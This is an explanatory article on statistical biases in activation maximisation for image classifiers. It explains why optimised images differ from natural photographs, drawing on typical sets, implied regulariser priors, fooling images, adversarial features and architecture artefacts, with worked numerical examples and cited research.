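# Statistical biases in activation maximisation: why optimised images differ from typical natural images

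## What is activation maximisation, and what makes an image typical?

Activation maximisation is a method for finding out what part of an image-recognition network responds to. A researcher picks the part, starts from an image of random noise and gradually changes the pixels until the part responds strongly. The finished image serves as a picture of what that part detects, and using the method this way is called feature visualisation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes a precedent in 1950s neuroscience, when Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. With an artificial network, researchers can go further and construct the preferred image from scratch.

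The resulting images seldom look like photographs, for two separate reasons. Telling these reasons apart requires some terms for describing the search and probability.

### Units and scores

A vision model computes many intermediate numbers from an image, layer by layer. A unit is the part of the model a researcher wants to explain, and the number it outputs for an image x is its score s(x), or activation. The simplest unit is a single neuron. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in the image, so the unit is often a channel, meaning all the outputs of one filter combined into one number. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and compute a list of numbers for each patch. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) treats one position in that list as the transformer's counterpart of a channel and aggregates its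 values over all patches.

A unit can also be an output class, such as "bell pepper". The score to maximise can then be the raw class score or the probability that the classifier computes from it with the softmax function, which exponentiates each raw score and divides by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. Zhu and Cangelosi maximise the raw score, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the softmax probability when the image should be selective for one class. They argue that raising the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" too, since the two animals look alike, and the image then fails to show what is peculiar to either. Because the two scores serve different purposes, an optimised image is hard to interpret without knowing which score produced it.

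A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes neurons awkward units to study, so much recent work uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained separately, that re-encodes the activations at some layer as a new and usually longer list of numbers. It keeps only the few largest entries, sets the rest to zero and rebuilds the original activations from what is left. Researchers hope that, with so few entries active at once, each will represent one concept. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, called a sparse-autoencoder feature, and the entry's value is the feature's score. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the fullest statistical account of what goes wrong with optimised images, uses features of this kind.

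### The search

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximisation and its name in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman credited them in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which visualised image classifiers. People use the method because searching a large collection of photographs for those with the highest scores leaves too much uncertain about what produces a high score.

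Nguyen and colleagues explain that complaint in detail. The collection of photographs may lack informative images. If a unit scores highly on a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from that photograph whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Looking at the nine top-scoring photographs, as is common, may also reveal only one of several kinds of thing that activate the unit. An optimised image should ideally contain what raises the score and leave out what merely tends to accompany it.

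The search goes like this:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the network on it and compute the gradient of s(x) with respect to the pixels. The gradient gives, for every colour value of every pixel, how fast the score would rise if that value rose slightly. For a colour image of 227 × 227 pixels that makes 154,587 numbers.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image: x ← x + ε ∂s/∂x.
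4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the score no longer rises much, when it passes a chosen level or when a fixed number of steps is up.

Training a network uses the same method, but it changes the network's weights to suit the images, whereas activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. Zhu and Cangelosi run 1,000 steps for every image.

The loop climbs to a local maximum, which may not be the highest possible score, and different starting noise may lead to a different maximum. Erhan and colleagues tried nine starting points for each unit, and to their surprise most led to roughly the same pattern. But their images were tiny (handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and patches of natural images of 12 × 12), and with patches of 20 × 20 the results no longer agreed.

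Run on the score alone, the loop tends to end in patterns that nobody can read, so practitioners nearly always add a second term:

x* = argmax over x of [ s(x) − λR(x) ]

Here R(x) is the regulariser, a penalty on images with some unwanted property, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For example, a smoothness penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which gives speckled images a high penalty. The loop is the same as before, except that step 3 now also moves the image in the direction that lowers R. Some regularisers blur the image slightly at each step instead of using a formula. The 2009 version also had no penalty, but Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step so that its norm, a measure of the overall size of its pixel values, matched the dataset average. Without a limit like this, the search can often raise the score just by increasing the contrast.

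### The likeliest outcome and the usual one

Whether x* resembles an ordinary photograph is a question about probability. Researchers treat photographs as random draws from a natural image distribution p. Nobody can write p down, but any large collection of photographs supplies samples from something like it. Two questions about an image sound similar but can have very different answers: how probable is this exact image under p, and would draws from p look like it? A biased coin illustrates the difference.

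Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone tosses it 1,000 times. The most likely single sequence is all heads, because heads is more likely than tails on every toss. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²²². Any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails has a probability of about 10⁻²⁹², roughly 10⁷⁰ times smaller. Yet nobody will ever see 1,000 heads, and practically every sequence people do see will have about 600 heads.

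This is because only one sequence is all heads, while about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ sequences have exactly 600. Multiplying that number by the probability of each sequence gives a 2.6% chance of exactly 600 heads. The number of heads falls between 549 and 651 in 99.9% of runs.

For continuous quantities such as pixel brightness, probability density replaces the probability of a single sequence. Adding up the density over a region gives its probability mass, which is the chance that a draw falls there. The mode is the point where the density is highest. As with the all-heads sequence, a mode can have very high density but almost no mass near it, because the region around it has so little volume.

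MacKay (2003) illustrates the effect in *The Source Coding Theorem*, a chapter of his information theory textbook. He samples fifteen strings of 100 binary digits, where each digit has a 10% chance of being a one. All fifteen contain scattered ones. Below them he prints the most probable string, 100 zeros, which looks like none of the fifteen even though it is over four million times as probable as any of them.

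### The typical set

Information theory has a definition for the region where the draws actually fall. It starts from the entropy H, which is the average of −log₂ P(x) over draws from the source, taken here per toss. For the 60% coin H is 0.971 bits. The typical set contains the sequences x of length N for which

| −(1/N) log₂ P(x) − H | < β

where β is a small tolerance. In words, these are the sequences whose probability is close to what a draw has on average. For any fixed β, the share of all draws that land in the set approaches 1 as N grows. With 1,000 tosses and β = 0.03 the set consists of the sequences with 549 to 651 heads, which is only about one in a thousand of all possible sequences. The all-heads sequence comes out at 0.737 bits per toss. It misses H by 0.234, and tossing the coin more often does not bring it any closer.

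MacKay warns that typical sequences are not all about equally probable. In the coin's typical set, a sequence with 651 heads is still nearly 10¹⁸ times as probable as one with 549. Zhou and colleagues use "typical set" more loosely, for any region that holds at least 1 − ε of the probability. Such a region may well include the mode, since adding one point doesn't change whether it meets the definition. It therefore makes no sense, on their definition, to say flatly that the mode is "outside the typical set", and they instead prove that little of the probability mass lies near the mode.

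A sequence can belong to the typical set and still look wrong. Six hundred heads in a row followed by 400 tails belongs to it, because the definition considers only the sequence's probability, which depends only on the number of heads. In real tossing, the longest run of heads in 1,000 tosses is usually around a dozen. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024), a position paper, classes this kind of typicality as necessary but not sufficient for realism. An image outside the typical set of p is therefore unrepresentative of photographs, but an image inside it may still be odd in some other way.

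### Distances between distributions

Later arguments compare whole collections of images with p, and they use two measures.

The KL divergence KL(q‖p) is the average, over draws x from q, of log(q(x)/p(x)). With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It is zero when q and p are equal, and infinite when q gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under p.

The total variation distance between q and p is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

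For a single toss, the divergence between the 60% coin and a fair one is 0.02 nats, and the total variation distance is 0.1. For 1,000 tosses, the divergence is a thousand times larger, at 20 nats. The total variation distance is above 0.99, close to its maximum of 1, because the 60% coin almost always gives more than 550 heads and the fair coin almost never does.

Neither measure can be used to assess a single image. If we treat the image as a distribution with all its mass at one point, its divergence from any p with a density is infinite and its total variation distance from p is 1, whether the image is a fine photograph or static. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (2026) describes the same problem in image compression, where constraints on distributions make realism a property of the ensemble of images, although people judge one image at a time.

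### Two ways to be unrepresentative

Zhou and colleagues observe that the image that maximises s(x) − λR(x) is also the mode of the distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)), because taking exponentials preserves order. The factor exp(−λR(x)) is in the position where a model of natural images should be. It is the implied prior, the distribution of images implicit in the choice of regulariser.

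One bias comes from presenting a mode as if it were a representative sample, which Zhou and colleagues call typical-set mismatch. It is like offering 1,000 heads as an example of what the coin does. Even a perfect regulariser, whose implied prior was p itself, would not remove this bias. It does harm when a viewer takes the optimised image for an example of what the unit ordinarily responds to, but the optimised image can still be informative. Erhan and colleagues compared optimised images with random samples from a network that could generate images, keeping the chosen unit switched on. The samples looked much more like the training data, whereas the optimised images looked like parts of images, and they thought these parts might represent the unit more accurately.

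The other bias comes from the regulariser. A smoothness penalty favours smooth images whichever unit is under study, so smoothness in the result may be a regularisation artefact that reflects no property of the unit. Drawing images at random instead of taking the mode would not remove this artefact, because the draws would still come from the implied prior and not from p. Similarly, tossing a 70% coin produces sequences typical of that coin, even if the aim is to describe a 60% one.

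## What happens when only the activation is optimised?

When λ is zero, the search maximises only the score and usually produces an unrecognisable image. For example, in their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues maximise the "bell pepper" score of CaffeNet, a photograph classifier. CaffeNet labels the resulting image a bell pepper, but people see only unnaturally coloured noise.

The noise is mostly high-frequency, meaning that brightness and colour change sharply between neighbouring pixels, whereas in photographs they mostly change gradually. Pixels also tend towards extreme values. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that carefully tuning the step size does not remove the noise. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit genuinely detects tends to appear as well, but the high-frequency patterns still dominate.

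When the same search starts from a photograph instead of noise, it often produces an adversarial example, an image that looks almost unchanged but gets a completely different label. In one well-known case, a network labelled a slightly altered photograph of a school bus "ostrich". Olah and colleagues think the noise in optimised images is closely related to adversarial examples, and much of the evidence about what the noise means comes from research on these examples.

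### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) measured how confident two networks could be about images that nobody recognises. They took the softmax probability of a class as the network's confidence. The first network, LeNet, classifies the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. The second, AlexNet, was trained to recognise 1,000 classes using the 1.3 million photographs of the ImageNet dataset.

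Besides gradient ascent, they used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. The algorithm stores the best image so far for each class. At each step it copies one of these images, changes the copy at random and runs the classifier on it. If the copy gets a higher confidence for some class than that class's stored image, it replaces that image.

Nguyen and colleagues ran this in two versions. One changed individual pixel values, starting from random noise. The other changed small formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which gives images with symmetry and repetition. People had already used such formulas to evolve pictures of recognisable objects, choosing by eye which pictures to breed from, and Nguyen and colleagues hoped that selecting by the classifier's scores would produce recognisable pictures too.

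| Images | Classifier | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved pixels, 200 generations | LeNet | 99.99% |
| Evolved formulas, 200 generations | LeNet | 99.99% |
| Evolved pixels, 20,000 generations | AlexNet | 21.59% |
| Evolved formulas, 5,000 generations | AlexNet | 88.11% |
| All 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs | AlexNet | 60.3% |
| Validation photographs that AlexNet classified correctly | AlexNet | 86.7% |

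The evolved digits looked nothing like handwriting. With AlexNet, evolving individual pixels failed for most classes, but it found images for 45 classes that scored at least 99%. People would not have recognised these images without being told the class. Gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, reached 99.99% with mostly unrecognisable images.

Many of the regular images contained some features of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. These features were often repeated many times across the image. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies by hand, the network's confidence often fell a little, so the repetition had been raising it.

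These figures show that an unrecognisable image can match a typical photograph, but not how far it can exceed the best one, because confidence stops at 100%. A confidence of 99.99% means that the exponential of the class's raw score is 9,999 times the sum of the exponentials for all other classes, compared with about 6.5 times at 86.7%. But some photographs may also reach 99.99%, and the gradient search was designed to stop at that level. Measuring the excess would require raw scores for both kinds of image. Confidence figures are no guide to the score of a neuron or channel, which often has no upper limit.

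### Why the search leaves photographs behind

A 227 × 227 colour image has 154,587 values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are roughly 10³⁷²⁰⁰⁰ possible images. Almost all of them look like random noise. AlexNet was trained on 1.3 million photographs, but its softmax divides a total probability of 100% among the same thousand classes for any image, even noise, and has no "none of these" class.

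To do well in training, a classifier only has to separate the photographs of each class from those of the others, so its training results don't depend on how it divides up the rest of the space of possible images. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest that the region a classifier assigns to a class may be much larger than the region occupied by photographs of that class. An image deep inside the assigned region can get very high confidence even if it is far from every photograph. They add that a model which also learned how probable each image is could be less confident about improbable ones, but no such model could handle ImageNet at the time.

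A made-up score for two neighbouring pixels shows why the search ends in noise and extreme values in particular. Let u and v be their brightness, from 0 to 1, and let

s = (u + v)/2 + b(u − v), with b = 1.

Suppose a model scores two neighbouring pixels, with brightness u and v between 0 and 1, as (u + v)/2 + b(u − v), and b is 1 after training. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly equal, say within 0.02 of each other, so the second term changes the score by at most 0.02. The value of b therefore hardly affects how well the model does on photographs, and training does little to constrain it. Photographs score at most about 1.01, when both pixels are bright. Optimising only the activation produces a white pixel beside a black one (u = 1, v = 0), which scores 1.5.

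An image contains tens of thousands of such pairs. In a photograph, their small differences have mixed signs and largely cancel out, but the search can give every difference the sign that raises the score. Real networks are more complicated, because their response to one pixel depends on many others, but small effects can accumulate in much the same way.

If the problem is that the training data lacked such images, adding them should help. Nguyen and colleagues tried this by giving each network an extra class for fooling images, retraining it and evolving new images against the retrained network. With LeNet they repeated the cycle through fifteen networks, and evolved images could still fool the last one. With AlexNet a single round cut the median confidence for evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable formula-made pictures into the extra class,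 although its training data contained no pictures like them. It had apparently learned to detect the style of formula-made images, which would not necessarily protect it from a search that produces another style.

### Grid patterns from strides and pooling

The layout of a convolutional network also adds patterns to the optimised image. Many convolutional layers shrink their output by moving the filter two or more pixels at a time, a distance called the stride.

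A filter three pixels wide with a stride of two covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each affect two outputs, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 affect only one. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the contributions from every output it affects. If every contribution were 1, the gradient would alternate between 1 and 2 along the row. In two dimensions the counts multiply to give 1, 2 or 4, which forms a checkerboard-like grid. Every step of the search adds this grid to the image.

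Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, tested the explanation with DeepDream, a variant of activation maximisation that amplifies whatever a whole layer responds to. The artefacts were severe when the image stayed in a fixed position. When they shifted the image at every step, the grid fell on different pixels each time and partly cancelled out.

In another experiment, image generators learned by following the gradient of a second network that judged their images. When the first layer of the judging network had a stride of two, the generated images showed a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels. The pattern was very mild when that layer was an ordinary convolution.

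Some of the noise in the DeepDream images was less regular. Odena and colleagues believe it comes from max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. Only the position that held that value receives any gradient.

Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, applied activation maximisation to networks that steer robot arms using camera images. They blurred, rescaled and shifted the optimised image at every step, but some high-frequency patterns remained, which they attributed to strided convolutions.

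Olah and colleagues consider strides and pooling an important part of the cause but say that they don't fully understand why the patterns form. Strides and pooling can't be the whole explanation, because the evolutionary algorithm uses no gradient and still found static that networks classified with high confidence as each of the ten digits and 45 ImageNet classes.

The gradient that produces the grid is calculated correctly, because a pixel that feeds into four outputs really can influence the score more than one that feeds into a single output. Odena and colleagues call the difference basically arbitrary, since it comes from the layout of the layers and not from anything in the photographs.

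### Does the network use the noise?

Olah and colleagues compare the noisy images to optical illusions and call them a kind of cheating, because they activate neurons in ways that don't occur in real life. If that is right, the noise is a by-product of an unrestricted search, and we lose little by removing it. But the network may rely on such patterns when it classifies photographs, where they are too faint for people to see. Removing them would then hide part of what the unit detects.

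The main evidence that networks rely on non-robust features comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a pattern a non-robust feature if it helps to predict a photograph's class but a tiny change to the pixels can destroy or reverse it.

To test whether such features exist, they altered photographs imperceptibly until a trained classifier assigned each one to a different class, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example. In one version they chose the new classes at random, so a picture's visible content gave no clue to its label. A new network trained only on these pictures still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The alterations must therefore have included features that help to classify real photographs, not just quirks of the first classifier.

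The experiment shows that patterns too faint to see can carry information about photographs. But it tested small changes to photographs that raised the scores of output classes, so it doesn't show that the noise in an image optimised from scratch, perhaps for a unit in the middle of the network, consists of the same patterns. Even where the noise does consist of them, an unrestricted search can make them far stronger than they ever are in a photograph.

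### Networks trained to resist small changes

Another way to investigate the noise is to change the network and repeat the search. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, did this with adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L, a measure of error, as small as possible over images x with labels y. Adversarial training first lets an opponent alter each image in the most damaging way:

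minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L_θ(x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the alteration and ε limits its overall size. Engstrom and colleagues set ε to 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The largest allowed alteration, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, would change each value by about 2 on a 0–255 scale.

One experiment used two ResNet-50s, a common type of convolutional network, one trained in the ordinary way and the other adversarially. It maximised the activation of units in the layer just before the class scores, using 200 steps of gradient ascent and no regulariser. The ordinary network gave images that looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image. The adversarially trained network gave recognisable patterns, such as stripes. The same unit produced the same kind of pattern whether the search started from noise or from a photograph, and the pattern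 also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

The two networks had the same layers and strides, and the search was the same, so only the weights differed. This is strong evidence that neither the search nor the layer layout makes illegible noise inevitable, and that much depends on what the network has learned.

The cleaner images from adversarially trained networks are much weaker evidence that the ordinary network was making good use of the noise. Adversarial training penalises sensitivity to small changes whether that sensitivity is useful or accidental, so we would expect cleaner images in either case.

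The accuracy figures suggest that some of the patterns lost through adversarial training were useful. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the ordinary network was 76.13% accurate and the adversarially trained one was 57.90% accurate. On a simpler version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, the figures were 98.01% and 92.39%. However, Engstrom and colleagues note that adversarial training on the full ImageNet is a hard learning problem in itself, which could account for some of the gap.

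The legible images also come from a different, adversarially trained network, so they can't show what a unit in the ordinary network detects. The two networks need not have matching units. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as imposing a human prior on what the network learns. Their search needs no regulariser because the weights already favour patterns that people can see.

### Later evidence

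Several later papers on adversarial examples reject a simple choice between meaningful patterns and meaningless noise. In this debate, a *feature* is a pattern in the data that helps with classification. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the imperceptible patterns count as features. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary image content, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. This objection concerns how widely useful the patterns are, so an ordinary classifier could still depend on them for its own task.

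*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of these small patterns seem meaningless in isolation but are entangled with larger, meaningful ones. It distinguishes them from patterns that are only artefacts of the dataset. If the noise in an optimised image contained entangled patterns, it would be related to what the unit visibly detects, even though nobody could tell by looking.

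Testing an image on a second network partly checks whether its pattern depends on an accident of the first network's weights. Such a pattern should fail on the second network, whereas one that is informative about photographs should often carry over. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images generated by formulas on one AlexNet and tested them on another that differed only in its random starting weights. On average, 64.4% of the images kept their label, far more than expected by chance with 1,000 classes. But only 6.1% scored above 99% on both networks, and of the images that kept their label, 96.6% scored higher on the network they were evolved on. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture, about a fifth kept their label. The images seem to combine patterns that work on several networks with others that work on only one, although the experiment used regular images, not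 static.

Recent work doesn't rule out either explanation. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the noise largely to high-frequency components in the gradient, but they also cite earlier evidence that networks classify photographs partly by high-frequency features that people may not recognise. They don't test how much each contributes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) divides adversarial examples into those that use non-robust features and "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one set of weights. The paper doesn't cover feature visualisation, but if the same division holds for optimised images, their noise may contain both kinds of pattern, and a penalty on high frequencies would suppress both.

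## What do hand-made regularisers add to the image?

With a regulariser, the optimised image shows stripes, eyes or whole objects instead of static, but some of what appears comes from the regulariser rather than the unit. A hand-made regulariser is a simple rule that a researcher writes, rather than one that a model learns from data. Because the rule is simple, we can often predict what it will add.

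### Every penalty assumes a distribution of images

Recall that the image that maximises s(x) − λR(x) is also the mode of this density over images:

q(x) = exp(s(x) − λR(x)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1, and it exists whenever pixel values are bounded. It is the same for every image, so it does not affect which image is the mode.

The density is proportional to exp(s(x)) × exp(−λR(x)), and only the first factor depends on the unit. The second factor is the implied prior, the distribution that would remain if every image had the same score.

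Bayes' rule has the same form, since it multiplies a prior belief by a factor for the evidence. If s(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to "bell pepper", the match is exact, and q describes what bell pepper images look like to someone who believes the implied prior. The score of a neuron or channel isn't the logarithm of a probability, so the match is only an analogy for those scores. Zhou and colleagues call the method "MAP-like", after maximum a posteriori estimation, the statistical term for reporting the mode of such a distribution.

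The effect of the weight λ depends on the scale of the score. Multiplying the score by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing λ by ten. A λ that suits one channel may therefore be far too weak for another with higher scores, and the second channel's image will look noisier only because of this difference in scale.

Leaving out the regulariser also amounts to assuming a prior, as Nguyen and colleagues point out in their 2019 survey. Under that prior, all images are equally likely, and nearly all possible images look like random noise.

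The simplest penalty is on the pixel norm, R(x) = ½ × the sum of the squared pixel values, measured from the average image. Its gradient is x itself, so the update becomes

x ← (1 − ελ)x + ε ∂s/∂x

and each step shrinks the image slightly towards the average. The implied prior is a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/λ for each pixel. It treats the pixels as independent, so a draw from it is static again, only with moderate contrast. We should therefore expect this penalty to tame extreme pixel values and do little about high-frequency patterns. Some researchers use a higher power than the square, which punishes extreme values harder and leaves moderate ones almost alone, but still ignores how neighbouring pixels relate.

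### One unit under two penalties

A smoothness penalty does compare neighbours. A made-up unit shows how much difference this makes.

Any image is a sum of waves, each with a spatial frequency f (the number of light-dark cycles across the image) and an amplitude x_f. Suppose that the unit gives every frequency the same weight w:

s(x) = sum over f of w x_f

For the penalty, take the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A wave with twice the frequency is twice as steep, so its squared differences are about four times as large. Apart from constants, that gives

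R(x) = ½ × sum over f of f² |x_f|²

Setting the derivative of s − λR to zero for each frequency gives w − λf²x_f = 0, so the optimum is

x_f = w / (λf²)

The unit weighs frequencies 2 and 16 equally, but the regulariser makes frequency 2 appear (16/2)² = 64 times as strongly as frequency 16.

Penalising the pixel norm gives a different image for the same unit. The sum of squared pixel values is proportional to the sum of squared amplitudes, so there is no f² factor and the optimum is x_f = w/λ at every frequency. In photographs, amplitude falls roughly as 1/f. The table gives all amplitudes relative to frequency 2.

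| Frequency | Weight in the unit | Optimum with pixel-norm penalty | Optimum with smoothness penalty | Photographs, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1/64 | 1/8 |

One optimised image has more fine detail than a photograph would, and the other has less. A viewer who saw only the less detailed image might conclude that the unit detects broad, soft shapes.

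Samples from the prior implied by the smoothness penalty have the same 1/f spectrum as photographs, because x_f has a standard deviation of 1/(√λ f) under that prior. The optimum is smoother because it is a mode and lacks the samples' random variation. The samples still don't look like photographs. A sharp edge needs many waves that line up, but the waves in each sample are independent of one another, so the samples look more like clouds.

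Comparing two units under the same penalty partly avoids the problem. If a second unit has weights v_f where the first has w_f, the ratio of the two optima at each frequency is v_f/w_f, because λf² cancels. So we can learn about the units from the difference between two images made the same way, even when we can't from either image alone. The cancellation is exact only for linear scores, and real networks aren't linear, but the same reasoning supports using one fixed procedure for all units.

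### Blurring and smoothness penalties

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, which Yosinski and colleagues published in 2015, introduced several regularisers meant for use in combination. One of them blurs the image a little at every step instead of subtracting a penalty:

x ← blur(x) + ε ∂s/∂x

Blurring multiplies the amplitude of each wave by a factor b_f, which is near 1 for slow waves and near 0 for fast ones. With the linear unit, the image stops changing when x_f = b_f x_f + εw, which gives x_f = εw/(1 − b_f). For the usual Gaussian blur, 1 − b_f grows roughly as f² while f is small, so slow waves follow the same 1/f² rule as before. The fastest waves contain only what the latest step added. Blurring therefore behaves much like a smoothness penalty, even though the objective doesn't include one. Some operations of this kind don't correspond to a penalty, and for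 those the implied prior is only an approximate description.

Neither method limits the average brightness or colour of the image. Both do not affect frequency 0, so the formula gives it an unlimited amplitude. This is one reason people combine smoothing with a pixel norm or clip the pixel values.

The most common smoothness penalty is the total variation penalty (not to be confused with the total variation distance between distributions). It adds up the sizes of the differences between neighbouring pixels without squaring them. Suppose brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a row of pixels. If the differences were squared, a single jump would have a penalty of 1 and ten steps of 0.1 would have a penalty of only 0.1, so squaring strongly favours the gradual change. Without squaring, both have a penalty of 1, so a sharp edge can remain. Faint texture is penalised much more. A row of 100 pixels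 that alternates between 0.45 and 0.55 has a penalty of 9.9, almost ten times that of the edge. We should therefore expect flat areas with clear outlines, whatever texture the unit responds to.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, compared these methods on the output classes of CaffeNet. Gaussian blur made objects easier to recognise but removed sharp edges. The total variation penalty preserved the edges, and used alone it gave fairly good images. Blurring worked about as well as the penalty when they reduced the blur radius during the search and also shifted the image at random. They judged all these results by eye and describe their comparison as subjective.

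They also noticed that very strong smoothing tends to produce one blurry object in the centre, while weaker smoothing produces many objects. The strength of the smoothing penalty can therefore change the number of objects as well as their sharpness.

### Random shifts, rotations and rescaling

Another approach randomly shifts, rotates or resizes the image before each step. Averaged over many steps, the search maximises the mean score of the transformed versions of x. This mean equals s(x) minus the average drop in score when the image is transformed, so the average drop acts as a penalty. The penalty depends on the unit, so this approach does not imply the same prior for all units.

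For a linear unit, random shifts act as a filter. If the shift is zero or one pixel with equal probability, stripes one pixel wide have no average effect on the score, because a one-pixel shift swaps light for dark and the contributions from the two shifts cancel. Stripes that repeat every 32 pixels keep 99.5% of their effect.

In the 2016 comparison, Nguyen and colleagues optimised random 227 × 227 regions of a 272 × 272 canvas. The images were crisp, but they still had unnatural colours and repeated fragments that didn't fit together. The network never scored the finished canvas as a whole.

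Random transformations can also hide a property of the unit. Suppose a unit responds to vertical edges but not to horizontal ones. If the search applies random rotations through every angle, vertical and horizontal edges get the same average score, and the image can't show which the unit prefers. Small rotations hide less, but they still favour patterns that activate the unit even when rotated.

Networks that detect a known pattern offer a rare way to check what regularisers add to the image. In *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022) drew artificial lesions on about half of 136,080 brain-scan slices. The lesions were sharp-edged squares in one dataset and soft-edged circles in another. Networks trained to spot them reached over 99% balanced accuracy, so the researchers knew what the units had to detect.

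They then applied different regularisers to the same channel of the square-lesion network. Rotating, shifting and resizing all left artefacts at the borders of the image. Resizing also tended to sharpen it, while random cropping zoomed in and smoothed it. The total variation method smoothed the image subtly, and a second smoothing filter did so too drastically. Random changes of brightness altered the contrast. (They call these changes "jitter", a word that most other papers use for random shifts.)

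The lesions were nevertheless recognisable. Optimised images from the square-lesion network contained sharp rectangles, and those from the other network contained rounder patterns with softer edges. Comparing units, the approach supported by the linear example, therefore gave the right answer. A third network, which classified scans by sex with 92% balanced accuracy, produced images that Eitel and colleagues found hard to interpret. No one knew in advance what that network should detect, so there was no way to tell whether the difficulty came from the regulariser or the unit.

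### Searching in Fourier coordinates

The way an image is represented during optimisation can also act as an implicit regulariser. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues popularised a method that adjusts the amplitudes of waves (Fourier coordinates) instead of pixels. It scales the waves so that low-frequency ones change more easily than high-frequency ones.

In the linear example, let x_f = z_f/f and let the search adjust z_f. By the chain rule the gradient for z_f is w/f, so each step adds εw/f to z_f and therefore εw/f² to x_f. Starting from a blank image, T steps give

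x_f = εTw / f²

This is exactly the optimum under the smoothness penalty with λ = 1/(εT), although the objective now contains no penalty at all.

The new coordinates change which maximum the search reaches and what the image looks like when the search stops, but not which images have the highest scores. The optimiser also affects the image. Some optimisers take steps of roughly equal size in every coordinate, whatever its gradient, and x_f would then fall as 1/f, like the amplitudes in photographs. A caption that reports "no regulariser" can therefore mislead readers about what shaped the image, even when the formula has no regularisation term.

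### Starting images and centred objects

The methods described so far deal mostly with differences between nearby pixels. Nguyen and colleagues conclude in their survey that hand-made regularisers match only the local statistics of photographs. A "bell pepper" image may have plausible skin and shading but show pieces of pepper scattered across the whole picture.

They explained the scattering in 2016. A step towards "ostrich" both strengthens the ostriches already in the image and draws new pieces of ostrich elsewhere, and the gradient doesn't separate the two. Most ImageNet photographs, by contrast, show one object near the centre. They therefore designed a search that favours the centre:

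1. Smooth heavily at first, so that a single blurry object forms.
2. Over three phases of 150 steps each, reduce the smoothing and enlarge the canvas, always choosing the region to optimise from near the middle.
3. Update only the centre for 30 steps, to sharpen the object without starting new ones.
4. Finish with 10 steps anywhere on the canvas, to even out the sharpness.

The images had far fewer repeated fragments. But a centred object in such an image is not evidence that the unit prefers centred objects, because the procedure would put one there anyway. The procedure may even remove something the unit responds to, as the repeated copies in the fooling images suggest.

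Their other remedy was to change the starting point. They sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten groups, using the activations of a late layer. For each group, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre and started the search from that blurry mean image. This was meant to show the different kinds of thing that activate a unit, such as red and green peppers, but it also made the colours and overall layout more realistic.

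Some of that realism came from the starting image. For the "milk can" class, the centre-weighted search alone produced a can without any setting. When it started from a mean image with a blurry brown surface, it produced a can on a table. Because the surface was already in the starting image, the table doesn't show that the network learned that milk cans stand on tables, though it may well have.

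In other cases the result depended more on the unit than on the starting image. A search for "ostrich" that began from a mean image of mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes still ended in ostriches. One unit in a fully connected layer gave something like a turtle with goggles even when the search began from human faces or cars. If a feature appears in every search from several unrelated starting images, it is unlikely to come from the start, though it can still come from a regulariser that all the runs share.

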